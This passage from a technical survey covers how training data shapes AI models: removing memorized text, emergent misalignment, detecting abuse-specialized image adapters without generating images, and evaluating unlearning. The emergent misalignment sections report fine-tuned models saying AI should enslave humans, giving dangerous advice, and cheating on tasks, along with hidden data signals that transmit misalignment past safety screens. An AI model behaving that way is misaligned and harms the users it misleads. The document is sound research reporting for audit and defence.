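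Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and 0 for 999 other texts, while another has a curvature of 2 for all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 2, so removing the directions with low average curvature should damage memorized passages more than general skills.

Merullo and colleagues did this in three layers of OLMo 2 7B. They first collected passages that the model recited almost perfectly, then removed the flat directions and tested it again:

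| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Editing the model reduced exact recitation of training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, recitation fell to 16.1%, compared with 60% for an earlier method that had to train on examples of the text to be removed. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

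The damage to arithmetic was very specific. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, correctly finding 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, and the experiment doesn't show which. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as the head of a company, fell by up to 78%.

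So a task's dependence on these weights doesn't prove that the model memorized the answers. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim to have erased anything permanently, since further training may bring memorized text back. Curvature also may not work as a score for single items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined image generators using a related measure based on changes to the image instead of the weights. The measure could show when a model had started memorizing, but it did not reflect how many copies of an image were in the training data.

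### Confining memorization to chosen neurons

Developers might find it easier to remove memorized text if they decided in advance where the model would store it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first showed why removal is difficult after ordinary training. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 items repeated 128 times. The repeated items were ordinary stories in one version and stories followed by random tokens in the other. They then tried to find and delete the neurons that had memorized these items. Deleting the neurons for ordinary stories harmed the model's general language ability more than deleting those for random tokens. A developer who can remove canaries (test sequences planted in the training data) made of random tokens may therefore still be unable to remove a patient's letter without damaging the model.

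Assigning separate neurons to repeated texts and to all other texts worked badly. Repeated texts changed only the memorization neurons, and all other texts changed only the general neurons. The general neurons therefore learned nothing from the repeated texts, and they also came to depend on the memorization neurons. Deleting the memorization neurons then made the model worse at predicting new stories.

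In Ghosal and colleagues' alternative, every text trains a large shared set of neurons. Each text also has an identifier that switches on the same reserved neurons, called "sinks", each time the text appears. Other texts rarely disturb those neurons, so details specific to the text build up there, while patterns common to many texts build up in the shared neurons. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

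Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models still predicted new text about as well as ordinarily trained models. A good deal of memorization remained, and the researchers did not test whether a determined attacker could extract it.

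The method also requires copies of a text to share an identifier. In a smaller test, it still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%. A hospital would probably have to give all forty near-identical notes about a patient the same identifier. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have used a similar idea to confine dangerous knowledge to parameters that a developer can remove.

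### Emergent misalignment

Harmful data can change a model's general disposition even if the model never repeats any of it. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw.

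As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. But it gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI systems should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to people who asked for ordinary help. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker models.

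To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues trained comparison models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. None of these models became similarly misaligned. The third comparison is the most informative because it shows that the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention that the assistant's responses seem to imply.

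This is mostly generalization by the definitions used for single items. No training response said that AI systems should enslave anyone, and the effect came from a pattern across thousands of examples. So even if a developer shows that a model memorized no harmful documents, harmful documents may still have affected it.

The size and stability of the effect remain unclear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies a lot between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will be misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. Differences in response length explained most of why a few good examples seemed to correct the model almost at once. An audit that compares harmful and harmless training sets should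 therefore match them on length and format, as with controls for single documents.

### When no example looks responsible

Attribution methods can identify which training examples contribute most to emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), retraining on examples with high influence scores made models more misaligned, and retraining on those with low scores made them less so. But the most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers could not convincingly explain what made an example influential. Advice that was more wrong or more assertive tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

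Tracing the behaviour back to pretraining is harder still. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used internal features linked to misaligned behaviour to find related web documents. Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned versions of these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs derived from them did. The web documents may have contributed during pretraining, alongside many others, but their high attribution scores did not show that they could cause the behaviour by themselves.

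Sometimes a reader would find nothing wrong with any of the training examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated lists of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining lists could still make another model misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

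The effect of harmful examples can also depend on the harmless data around them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on examples of cheating on tasks. Training on these examples alone had almost no broader effect, with 6.7% of the model's answers misaligned, about the same as before training. Replacing most of them with clean examples of the same kind raised the rate to 15.7% under the instructions that had accompanied the cheating, but did not change it under ordinary instructions.

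Clarke and colleagues attribute the effect to the contrast that the clean examples provide. If every training example has both the unusual instructions and the bad behaviour, nothing in the data links the behaviour to those instructions in particular. Adding examples of good behaviour under normal instructions creates that link.

Tests of single items can easily come back negative in such cases, since the model may not repeat any of the text. A membership test can show that a developer trained the model on a set of insecure code, but it would detect secure code just as readily, so it can't show how the code affected the model's behaviour.

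Removing one example at a time doesn't help much in tracing a behaviour to many examples. If 6,000 examples contributed equally to a misalignment rate of 20%, removing one would lower the rate by about 0.003 percentage points. Even if training runs didn't vary, an auditor would need more than a billion answers from each model for that difference to reach two standard errors. The examples may also be redundant, and then removing even half of them might change little.

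In Clarke and colleagues' results, the misaligned behaviour depended on both the suspicious files and the clean ones, which also makes it harder to trace. An auditor who trained a test model only on the suspicious files would see a normal rate of misalignment and might clear them, and inspecting the clean files would reveal nothing wrong.

To trace a behaviour, the auditor should therefore test whole collections within the mixture the developer used. This means training several models on the full mixture and several more with the suspected collection replaced by a matched harmless one, as Betley and colleagues did with secure code. If there are too many collections to test, influence scores can help choose which to try first. Some test questions should match the style of the training data. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for responses formatted like code,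 and in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a test with only ordinary instructions would have missed the change completely.

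## Testing image models for illegal material without generating it

An auditor who suspects that a model memorized a novel can prompt it for the text and check the output. If the suspected item is an image of child sexual abuse, a successful test reproduces the image, which is a crime in many countries and a new harm to the child. Even an unsuccessful test may be illegal. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that several jurisdictions, including the United States, prohibit attempts to generate such material, whatever the person's intent.

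Auditors therefore need methods that never produce an image. The right method depends on which of three questions they want to answer:

| Question | Method that generates nothing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Was illegal material in the training data? | Compare the data with digital fingerprints of known images | Misses images that nobody has catalogued |
| Did the model memorize a particular image? | Compare the model's loss on that image with its loss on controls | The auditor must lawfully hold the image, and the signal is often weak |
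| Can the model produce such material by combining things it learned from lawful images? | Examine the model's weights or internal activity | Existing tests only cover add-ons trained for a purpose |

### LAION-5B and memorized images

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned web images, included links to known child abuse images. They compared fingerprints of the images with those of catalogued abuse material, and a child-protection organization helped confirm more than 1,000 matches. Developers had already used parts of the list to train popular image generators. The publisher took the list offline.

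The discovery established what was in the dataset, but not whether any particular model had trained on those images or memorized them. A model may not have trained on them because developers usually filter such a list and use only part of it.

Image generators memorize some of their training data. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment that looked for copies of 350,000 training images and found 109 near-copies, or about one in 3,200. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material, and NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery of adults.) The experiment used the most duplicated images in the data, so the rate for ordinary images is probably lower. However, it missed any images the model had memorized but did not produce.

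Whether a model memorized a specific abuse image could matter in court. British and American guidance treats data that can be converted into an illegal image the same way as the image itself, so that offenders can't escape the law by storing a compressed file. If a person could recover an abuse image from a model's weights, the existing offences might cover the model too. Mai and colleagues consider this unresolved. A compressed file corresponds to one image, while a model's weights encode a function learned from the whole dataset. Policy work on privacy and copyright suggests that recovery has to be easy before it counts, but nobody has settled how easy.

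An organization that lawfully holds a known image could test whether a model memorized it without generating anything. Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to predict random noise added to pictures. The organization could add noise to the image, measure the model's error in predicting that noise, and compare it with the error on matched images from outside the training data.

This is membership inference, and it has the same weaknesses as it does for text. Mai and colleagues say that enforcement would require high confidence at a very low false positive rate, which existing tests on image models don't consistently provide. The tests work better on small add-ons trained heavily on a few pictures, as abuse-specialized add-ons often are. The investigator still has to know which image to test. It may be more useful to ask whether a model was trained on images of a particular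 child, but Mai and colleagues know of no established way to show that a model learned the child's identity together with sexual imagery.

Developers can also plant lawful canary images to measure how readily their own training procedure memorizes pictures.

### Combining lawful concepts

A model may be able to produce illegal material even if its training data contained none. Suppose a dataset has many photographs of children and many of adults wearing glasses, but none of a child wearing glasses. A diffusion model trained on it can probably still generalize and draw one, because it learned from the captions what children and glasses look like.

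A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on lawful adult pornography may combine the two in the same way. Removing only the illegal images would not be enough, so child-safety organizations advise developers to keep all images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this advice using a child wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for the illegal material. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned images. The best method found 94% of them, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions of images. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the output.

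After filtering, producing the stand-in took only a few more attempts, and the children in the pictures looked older. Even if the filter had been perfect, anyone with a model's weights could restore the missing concept through further training. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection to models available only through a company's service, and none to models whose weights are public.

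The filters also affected lawful uses. The filtered models had trouble generating playgrounds, and young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". An earlier research group went further and removed all people from its training data. It could no longer get the model to draw people, but few developers would want to sell an image generator with that limitation.

The stand-in is easier to study than the real target, and results for glasses may not carry over exactly. Still, the experiment shows why a clean training set is poor evidence that a model is safe. An auditor who finds no illegal images in the data can rule out memorization of such images, but learns little about what the model can generate by combining concepts.

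### Testing an add-on's effect on random noise

Two studies from 2026 examine adapters, small files that change what an existing image model produces. The studies call them LoRAs, after the most common training method. Adapters take little computing power to train and are easy to share, and offenders use them to specialize general models for abuse imagery. A platform that hosts adapters can't rely on uploaders' descriptions of them. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters and found detailed training records in only about a fifth.

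Suriyakumar and colleagues, a group from two universities and the child-safety organization Thorn, published their test in April. It has four steps:

1. Attach the adapter to its base model.
2. Feed in random noise, with no written prompt, and let the model run through its usual steps for removing noise.
3. Record the activity of selected internal layers at each step, without ever converting the result into a picture.
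4. Average these records over all the steps and noise inputs, and give the averages to a simple classifier trained on labelled adapters.

If one internal value averages 0.2 for ordinary adapters and 0.7 for specialized ones, a new adapter that averages 0.6 is probably specialized. The real classifier combines many such values.

The researchers developed the test on lawful data, training 1,000 adapters on non-sexual images and 1,000 on adult pornography. They varied the datasets and training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't use those settings as a shortcut. They also checked whether the classifier could tell apart adapters trained on two different non-sexual datasets. A classifier that detects sexual content should fail at this, and on two of the three base models it did little better than guessing. A simpler classifier that used the raw weights could often tell such datasets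 apart, so its results partly reflected which dataset the images came from.

A second check used adapters from a public platform, where sexual adapters tended to make larger changes to the weights. When the researchers evened out the size of these changes, the AUC of the raw-weights classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of the noise test rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

The researchers then evaluated the test on real abuse-specialized adapters, which authorized organizations held throughout. The researchers never possessed these adapters or any abuse images. There were 18, 34 and 74 adapters for the three base models, and the test identified all of them. Its false positive rate on other adapters ranged from under 1% to about 4%, depending on the base model and on whether the adapters were sexual. Some of the flagged adult adapters may not be errors, because their makers could have trained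 them on illegal images.

A method that identifies every adapter in a small sample could still have a substantial miss rate. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 15% when the method identifies 18 out of 18, and 4% when it identifies 74 out of 74. The abuse-specialized adapters also came from a different source than the others. The paper withholds details about them for good reason, but this means readers can't check whether the two groups differ in anything besides content. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that their results don't amount to near-perfect detection in deployment.

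### Reading an adapter's weights

Africa and colleagues, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a test in July that doesn't run the model at all. An adapter changes a layer by adding a table of numbers, ΔW, to its weights. In a simplified case,

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

where a is the cue in the input that activates the change, w is the direction in which the change pushes the layer's output, and γ is its strength. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), a = (1, 0) and γ = 5. The first column of ΔW is then (3, 4) and the second is (0, 0). Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives back (0.6, 0.8). If somebody halves the strength, the column becomes (1.5, 2), but its direction is still (0.6, 0.8). For real adapters, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the strongest such direction in each layer. A classifier then learns which directions go with which subjects.

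Africa and colleagues used apparent age as a stand-in for illegal material, training 300 adapters on artificial faces of children, youths or adults. The classifier separated the three groups with an average AUC of 0.993, and the noise test reached 0.967. Across seven kinds of lawful content, including birds and textures, the noise test scored 0.986 and the classifier 0.976, while combining the two gave at least 0.993.

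Of 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age, the age classifier confidently assigned none to an age group, so the true rate of such errors is probably below 0.5%. When the researchers trained adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the classifier's score for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces.

None of this shows how well the classifier would find abuse-specialized adapters, because it has learned only to recognize children. It would probably also flag an adapter that a children's illustrator made for a picture book. The researchers tested only lawful stand-ins and say that success on these doesn't guarantee success on adapters that combine children with sexual content. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the test but withheld the details.

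### What a positive result means

Both tests detect specialization, meaning they estimate what kind of material an adapter was trained on. A positive result doesn't show that the adapter memorized any particular image, because an adapter trained on thousands of pictures could specialize strongly without being able to reproduce any of them. A general model might also have memorized one illegal photograph that appeared many times in its training data, and neither test was designed to detect that.

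The tests also don't measure what a general model can do by combining concepts. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work on a base model without an adapter, so a negative result for an adapter doesn't rule out problems in the model it attaches to.

When few adapters are specialized for abuse, most of those a test flags may be false positives. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are specialized for abuse, and the test finds all 100. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 999 others, so only about 9% of the flagged adapters are specialized for abuse. At a rate of 4%, that share falls to 2.4%. The platform can use these flags to decide which uploads to hold for review, but they are far too weak as evidence to accuse an uploader.

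### Authorized testing in the UK

British law already prohibits making, possessing and distributing abuse images, including AI-generated ones. In a House of Lords debate, a speaker warned that testers could be prosecuted if their work created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The Home Office minister David Hanson argued that without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

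The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes a "technology testing defence", which lets a minister authorize chosen organizations to carry out tests that would otherwise be crimes. When the government announced the plan, the BBC article *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child-safety charities would be able to test models before release. The clause, as Parallel Parliament printed it, covered investigating whether somebody had made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether a technology could be used that way. In a memorandum to Parliament, the government also kept the option of fining authorized testers who break the safety conditions.

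The defence is not yet usable. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and the list of offences the defence can cover took effect on 29 June. In November, Mai and colleagues described the defence as commenced but not yet operational.

The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This offence was still not in force in late August. Once it is, even a test that generates nothing could be legally risky, because the tester has to possess the suspected adapter. The Act has defences for investigating crime and for the work of the regulator Ofcom and the security services. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers could also use the testing defence to let other organizations possess such models.

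Platforms that store users' files are protected if they didn't know what a file was and remove it promptly once they find out. The Act doesn't specify whether a flag from a detector that is usually wrong counts as knowledge.

Mai and colleagues found no comparable exemption for testers in the United States. American law on wholly synthetic images is also more complicated, because it can depend on whether an image is obscene or shows an identifiable child. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses how far the two countries have diverged. Because of these differences, a testing plan that a British lawyer has approved needs separate legal advice in the US.

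### Open problems

Many of the open problems that Mai and colleagues list arise because the British offence depends on what somebody made or adapted a generator for, while technical tests measure what it can do or what it was trained on. General-purpose models can also produce explicit images, so capability alone doesn't establish purpose. Investigators may have to rely on advertisements, file names or saved prompts, and a seized computer may contain none of these. Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecutions that could show how much evidence of specialization a court would require.

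The capability to produce illegal images may be spread over several files. A general editing model and an adapter that reproduces one person's face may each be harmless, but together they could produce abuse images of that person. A test that screens files one at a time could pass both. Researchers have no reliable way to measure how much each file contributes.

Publishing a detector also shows offenders what to avoid. In computer security, researchers usually report a weakness privately and wait for the maker to fix it. That doesn't work when the maker runs an abuse service and would use the report to escape detection.

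The most immediate question is whether results on lawful stand-ins hold for real abuse material. A model may represent the real material differently, and offenders may train adapters in ways that the stand-ins don't reproduce. The April study doesn't settle this because its final classifier was trained on real abuse-specialized adapters, which very few organizations are allowed to hold. The July classifier was trained only on stand-ins, and nobody has reported its accuracy on real abuse-specialized adapters. Once the testing defence is working, an authorized organization could run the July classifier, unchanged, on those adapters and publish only the true and false positive rates.

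## Checking that a deleted record no longer affects a model

A patient may ask a hospital to delete a record after the hospital has fine-tuned a model on it. Deleting the record from the database prevents further use but doesn't change the model's weights. The hospital therefore needs unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data. The chosen data are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data are called the retain set.

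### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning gives the same result as training without the forget set, apart from chance differences between training runs. The direct method is exact retraining, in which the developer repeats the original training without the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models. It is often feasible when the record entered only during fine-tuning, in which case the hospital can simply release the retrained model.

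Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, which takes much less compute than retraining from scratch. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set, so that each step raises the loss on the deleted texts. The method doesn't limit how far the loss rises, and it can damage the model's performance on everything else. Developers therefore often combine it with ordinary training on the retain set.

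Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the deleted texts as answers to avoid, and it pushes less hard as their probability falls. It minimizes

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is a text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a constant such as 0.1. The slope with respect to the text's log probability is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start. Once the probability has fallen to a ten-billionth of its original value, r^β is 0.1 and the slope is only 0.18. With gradient ascent, the slope stays at 1.

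SCRUB uses a copy of the original model as a teacher. It trains a student model to match the teacher's predictions on the data to be kept and to differ from them on the data to be forgotten.

### TOFU and MUSE

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped how researchers test these methods. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all the questions and answers, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors don't exist, the models could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning data.

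For each question, they divided the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer. If the false answers average 0.02 and the correct one has 0.10, the ratio is 0.2, so the model still assigns more probability to the correct answer. They then compared the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors, using a standard test of whether two distributions differ. The test's p-value is called the "forget quality", so a high value means the test found no clear difference between the two sets of ratios.

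None of the four methods tested reached a p-value of 0.05 with two authors to forget. With more authors, some models scored well but had become unusable. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported a forget quality (p-value) of 0.99 for two authors. But a high p-value is weak evidence of forgetting when there are few questions. Two authors have only 40 questions, so the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 30 percentage points at some value before p falls below 0.05.

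Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used news articles and the Harry Potter books instead. They measured word-for-word recall, knowledge of the content, traces of membership and performance on the retain set, as well as how methods cope with large forget sets and repeated requests. These are some of their results for news:

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Membership leakage | Knowledge of retained articles |
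|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Exact retraining | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

The retrained model scores well above zero on the first two measures because it can guess some of the wording and answers. A score of zero therefore goes beyond what deletion requires.

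The leakage column compares membership tests on the unlearned and retrained models:

leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

In this benchmark, an AUC near 0 means that the forgotten articles look like training data, and one near 1 means that they look unusually unfamiliar. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so a leakage of 108.1% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. The method made the forgotten articles so improbable that a membership test could pick them out almost perfectly, which Lee and colleagues call over-unlearning. Plain gradient ascent came closest to their tolerance of 5% in either direction, but it destroyed the model.

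Some studies use measures that reward over-unlearning. *SOUL* (2024) treats a lower membership AUC as better but has no retrained model to show how low the AUC should be. *KUDA* (2026) has such a model but counts any forgetting score above the retrained model's as complete removal.

### When a membership score near chance misleads

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes membership inference as a de facto standard for privacy audits, including tests of unlearning. The usual argument is that the model has forgotten the deleted records if a test can't distinguish them from records the model never saw (an AUC of about 0.5).

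This argument fails if the deleted and unseen records differ in some other way. Even a retrained model might then have an AUC far from 0.5, and an unlearned model that reaches 0.5 would behave differently from the retrained one. It also fails if unlearning has damaged the model so badly that it predicts every text poorly.

One experiment suggests that the problem is common. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) compared 234 unlearned image-and-text models with models trained only on the retain set. A membership test's success on an unlearned model was almost unrelated to the gap between that model's accuracy and the retrained model's (a correlation of −0.14, with a confidence interval that included zero).

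An AUC also averages over all the records, while a deletion request concerns particular people. When missing a member is the more serious error, Chen and colleagues suggest fixing a very low miss rate, such as 0.1%, and measuring how many non-members the test still correctly identifies. This applies to a hospital that wants to declare records forgotten.

### The reference-gated audit

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) present an audit that tests the comparison before it tests any unlearning method. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on sets of 1,000 texts, 200 of which formed the forget set. For each model, they used research abstracts from ArxivMIA and book excerpts from BookMIA, with three random seeds.

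The membership score is the model's loss on a text divided by the loss of the same model before fine-tuning. Each model was first retrained without the forget set to check whether this score could separate the forgotten texts from the proposed comparison texts. If the average AUC falls outside 0.45 to 0.55, the comparison isn't used to judge any method.

The abstracts passed, with AUCs of 0.474 for Llama and 0.473 for Qwen. The books failed, with AUCs of 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen. An AUC of 0.122 means a forgotten excerpt looked less familiar than a comparison excerpt in only 12.2% of random pairs. An auditor who trusted the comparison would have concluded that the Llama model still retained excerpts that were never in its fine-tuning data.

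BookMIA's comparison excerpts come from newer books, while the forgotten and retained excerpts both come from a pool of older ones. Training on the retained excerpts probably made the rest of that pool more predictable to the model. Checking the original model would not have revealed the problem, because its AUC before fine-tuning was about 0.46, close to the chance level of 0.5.

Gulati and Wunder then replaced the newer excerpts with 300 unused ones from the older pool. The AUC for the retrained Qwen model rose from 0.257 to 0.523, which is within the permitted range. They chose this repair after seeing the failure and didn't try it on Llama, so the result supports their explanation only for Qwen.

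**Ordinary drift.** A model's loss on the deleted records can also change for reasons unrelated to deletion. To measure this, Gulati and Wunder express changes as a share of the change that exact retraining causes:

targeted shift = (loss after unlearning − loss before) / (loss after exact retraining − loss before)

The denominator always uses the forget set, while the numerator can use either set. For the forget set, 0 means no change and 1 means the same change as retraining. Four controls gave these average shifts:

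| Control | Forget set removed? | Abstracts | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning repeated on all the data with new randomness | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Fine-tuned model updated on 200 new texts | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Exact retraining | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exact retraining, then the same update | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

A routine update can produce a shift of about 0.13 without any deletion, so a small shift is not evidence that a deletion method worked.

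An unlearned model has to meet every criterion at once. Suppose a hospital has validated its comparison letters and is checking one unlearned model. With invented numbers, the loss on the deleted letters was 2.00 before unlearning, 2.28 after it and 2.40 after exact retraining. The loss rose from 2.00 to 2.06 on retained letters and from 2.50 to 2.62 on letters outside the training data. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the ratio of two perplexities depends only on the difference in loss.

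| Criterion | Limit | This model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership AUC | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.48 | Pass |
| Targeted shift, deleted letters | At least 0.50 | 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70 | Pass |
| Targeted shift, retained letters | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15 | Pass |
| Perplexity ratio, retained letters | At most 1.10 | e^0.06 = 1.06 | Pass |
| Perplexity ratio, other letters | At most 1.10 | e^0.12 = 1.13 | Fail |

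This model fails because unlearning made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary letters. The unlearning run must also finish without numerical errors, and a method passes only if it succeeds with every random seed.

### No tested method passed

Gulati and Wunder applied the full audit to Llama and the research abstracts. Exact retraining passed with all three seeds. Gradient ascent with retain-set training, NPO with retain-set training, and SCRUB did not pass at any tested setting.

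Some badly damaged models would have passed if the membership test had been the only check. Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent at different strengths, and four of the settings had an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. At those four settings, perplexity on the retained texts rose at least 12-fold, and in the worst case 49-million-fold. Gradient ascent on the repaired book comparison reached an AUC of 0.501, but the model collapsed with two of the three seeds.

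Averaging over seeds can also hide failures. At one weaker setting, the averages met the limits for targeted shift and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

The study doesn't show that these methods always fail, because Gulati and Wunder tested small models, trained only a small set of added parameters, and allowed at most 100 unlearning updates. They fixed the limits for a pass before the main runs, but those limits are engineering choices, and different ones could change some verdicts. A pass also wouldn't rule out memorization, because a model that clearly retained ten of the 200 deleted records could still have an AUC within the limits.

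The targeted-shift formula requires a retrained model's loss on the same deleted records. A developer can run the audit on trial deletions to choose a method, but running the full audit on a real request would require retraining for that request too.

### Attacks that may teach the answer

Researchers can also test unlearning by trying to recover the deleted information, for example by briefly fine-tuning the model on related data or searching for a prompt that restores the answers. If the answers return, researchers often conclude that unlearning had only hidden them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the test itself may have taught the model the answers.

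Researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy also improved on questions about the other authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option, so an attack that trains on questions about the retained authors can seem to recover facts about the forgotten ones.

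Prompts can also supply information. One earlier attack used a computer-optimized prompt of 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a prompt of that length can encode roughly 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that the answers the attack recovered on a test of nearly 1,300 biology questions amount to about 1,430 bits. To show that this was a practical concern, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used it to optimize a prompt. That prompt raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not had this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may partly have helped the model use what it already knew, so the experiment doesn't show how much information the prompt supplied.

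The format of the test also affects the score. With the optimized prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information an attack can supply and reporting results for several formats.

A retrained model is a useful control here too, because an attack that teaches the answers should teach them to both the retrained model and the unlearned one. Khan and colleagues trained models on science questions with the answer options in varying orders. When they reordered the options for forgotten questions, the unlearned models answered 25% correctly and the retrained models answered 6% correctly. The test was the same for both, so the difference is good evidence that the unlearned models had kept some of the answers.

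Their study also shows how a badly prepared forget set can spoil such a comparison. MMBench, a popular benchmark for these models, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 distinct questions. A random split leaves copies of about half of the forgotten questions in the retain set, so a retrained model still learns them. Khan and colleagues therefore require proof that the original model had memorized the forget set and that the retain set contains no duplicates of it.

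### Certified unlearning

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee modelled on differential privacy. A method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. A small ε means that no test can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. If the original training was already differentially private with the same ε and δ for the deleted data, the model meets this standard without any unlearning.

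The usual way to obtain the guarantee is to prove that the unlearned weights lie within some distance Δ of the retrained ones, then add enough random noise to hide the difference. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the required standard deviation as

σ ≥ Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

If Δ is 0.01, δ is 10^-5 and ε is 0.5, the noise added to every weight has a σ of about 0.1, which could easily ruin a large network. Overestimating Δ can therefore greatly reduce the model's accuracy, and underestimating it invalidates the guarantee. Most of the proofs also assume a convex loss, which has no separate minima where training could end up, but neural networks don't meet that assumption.

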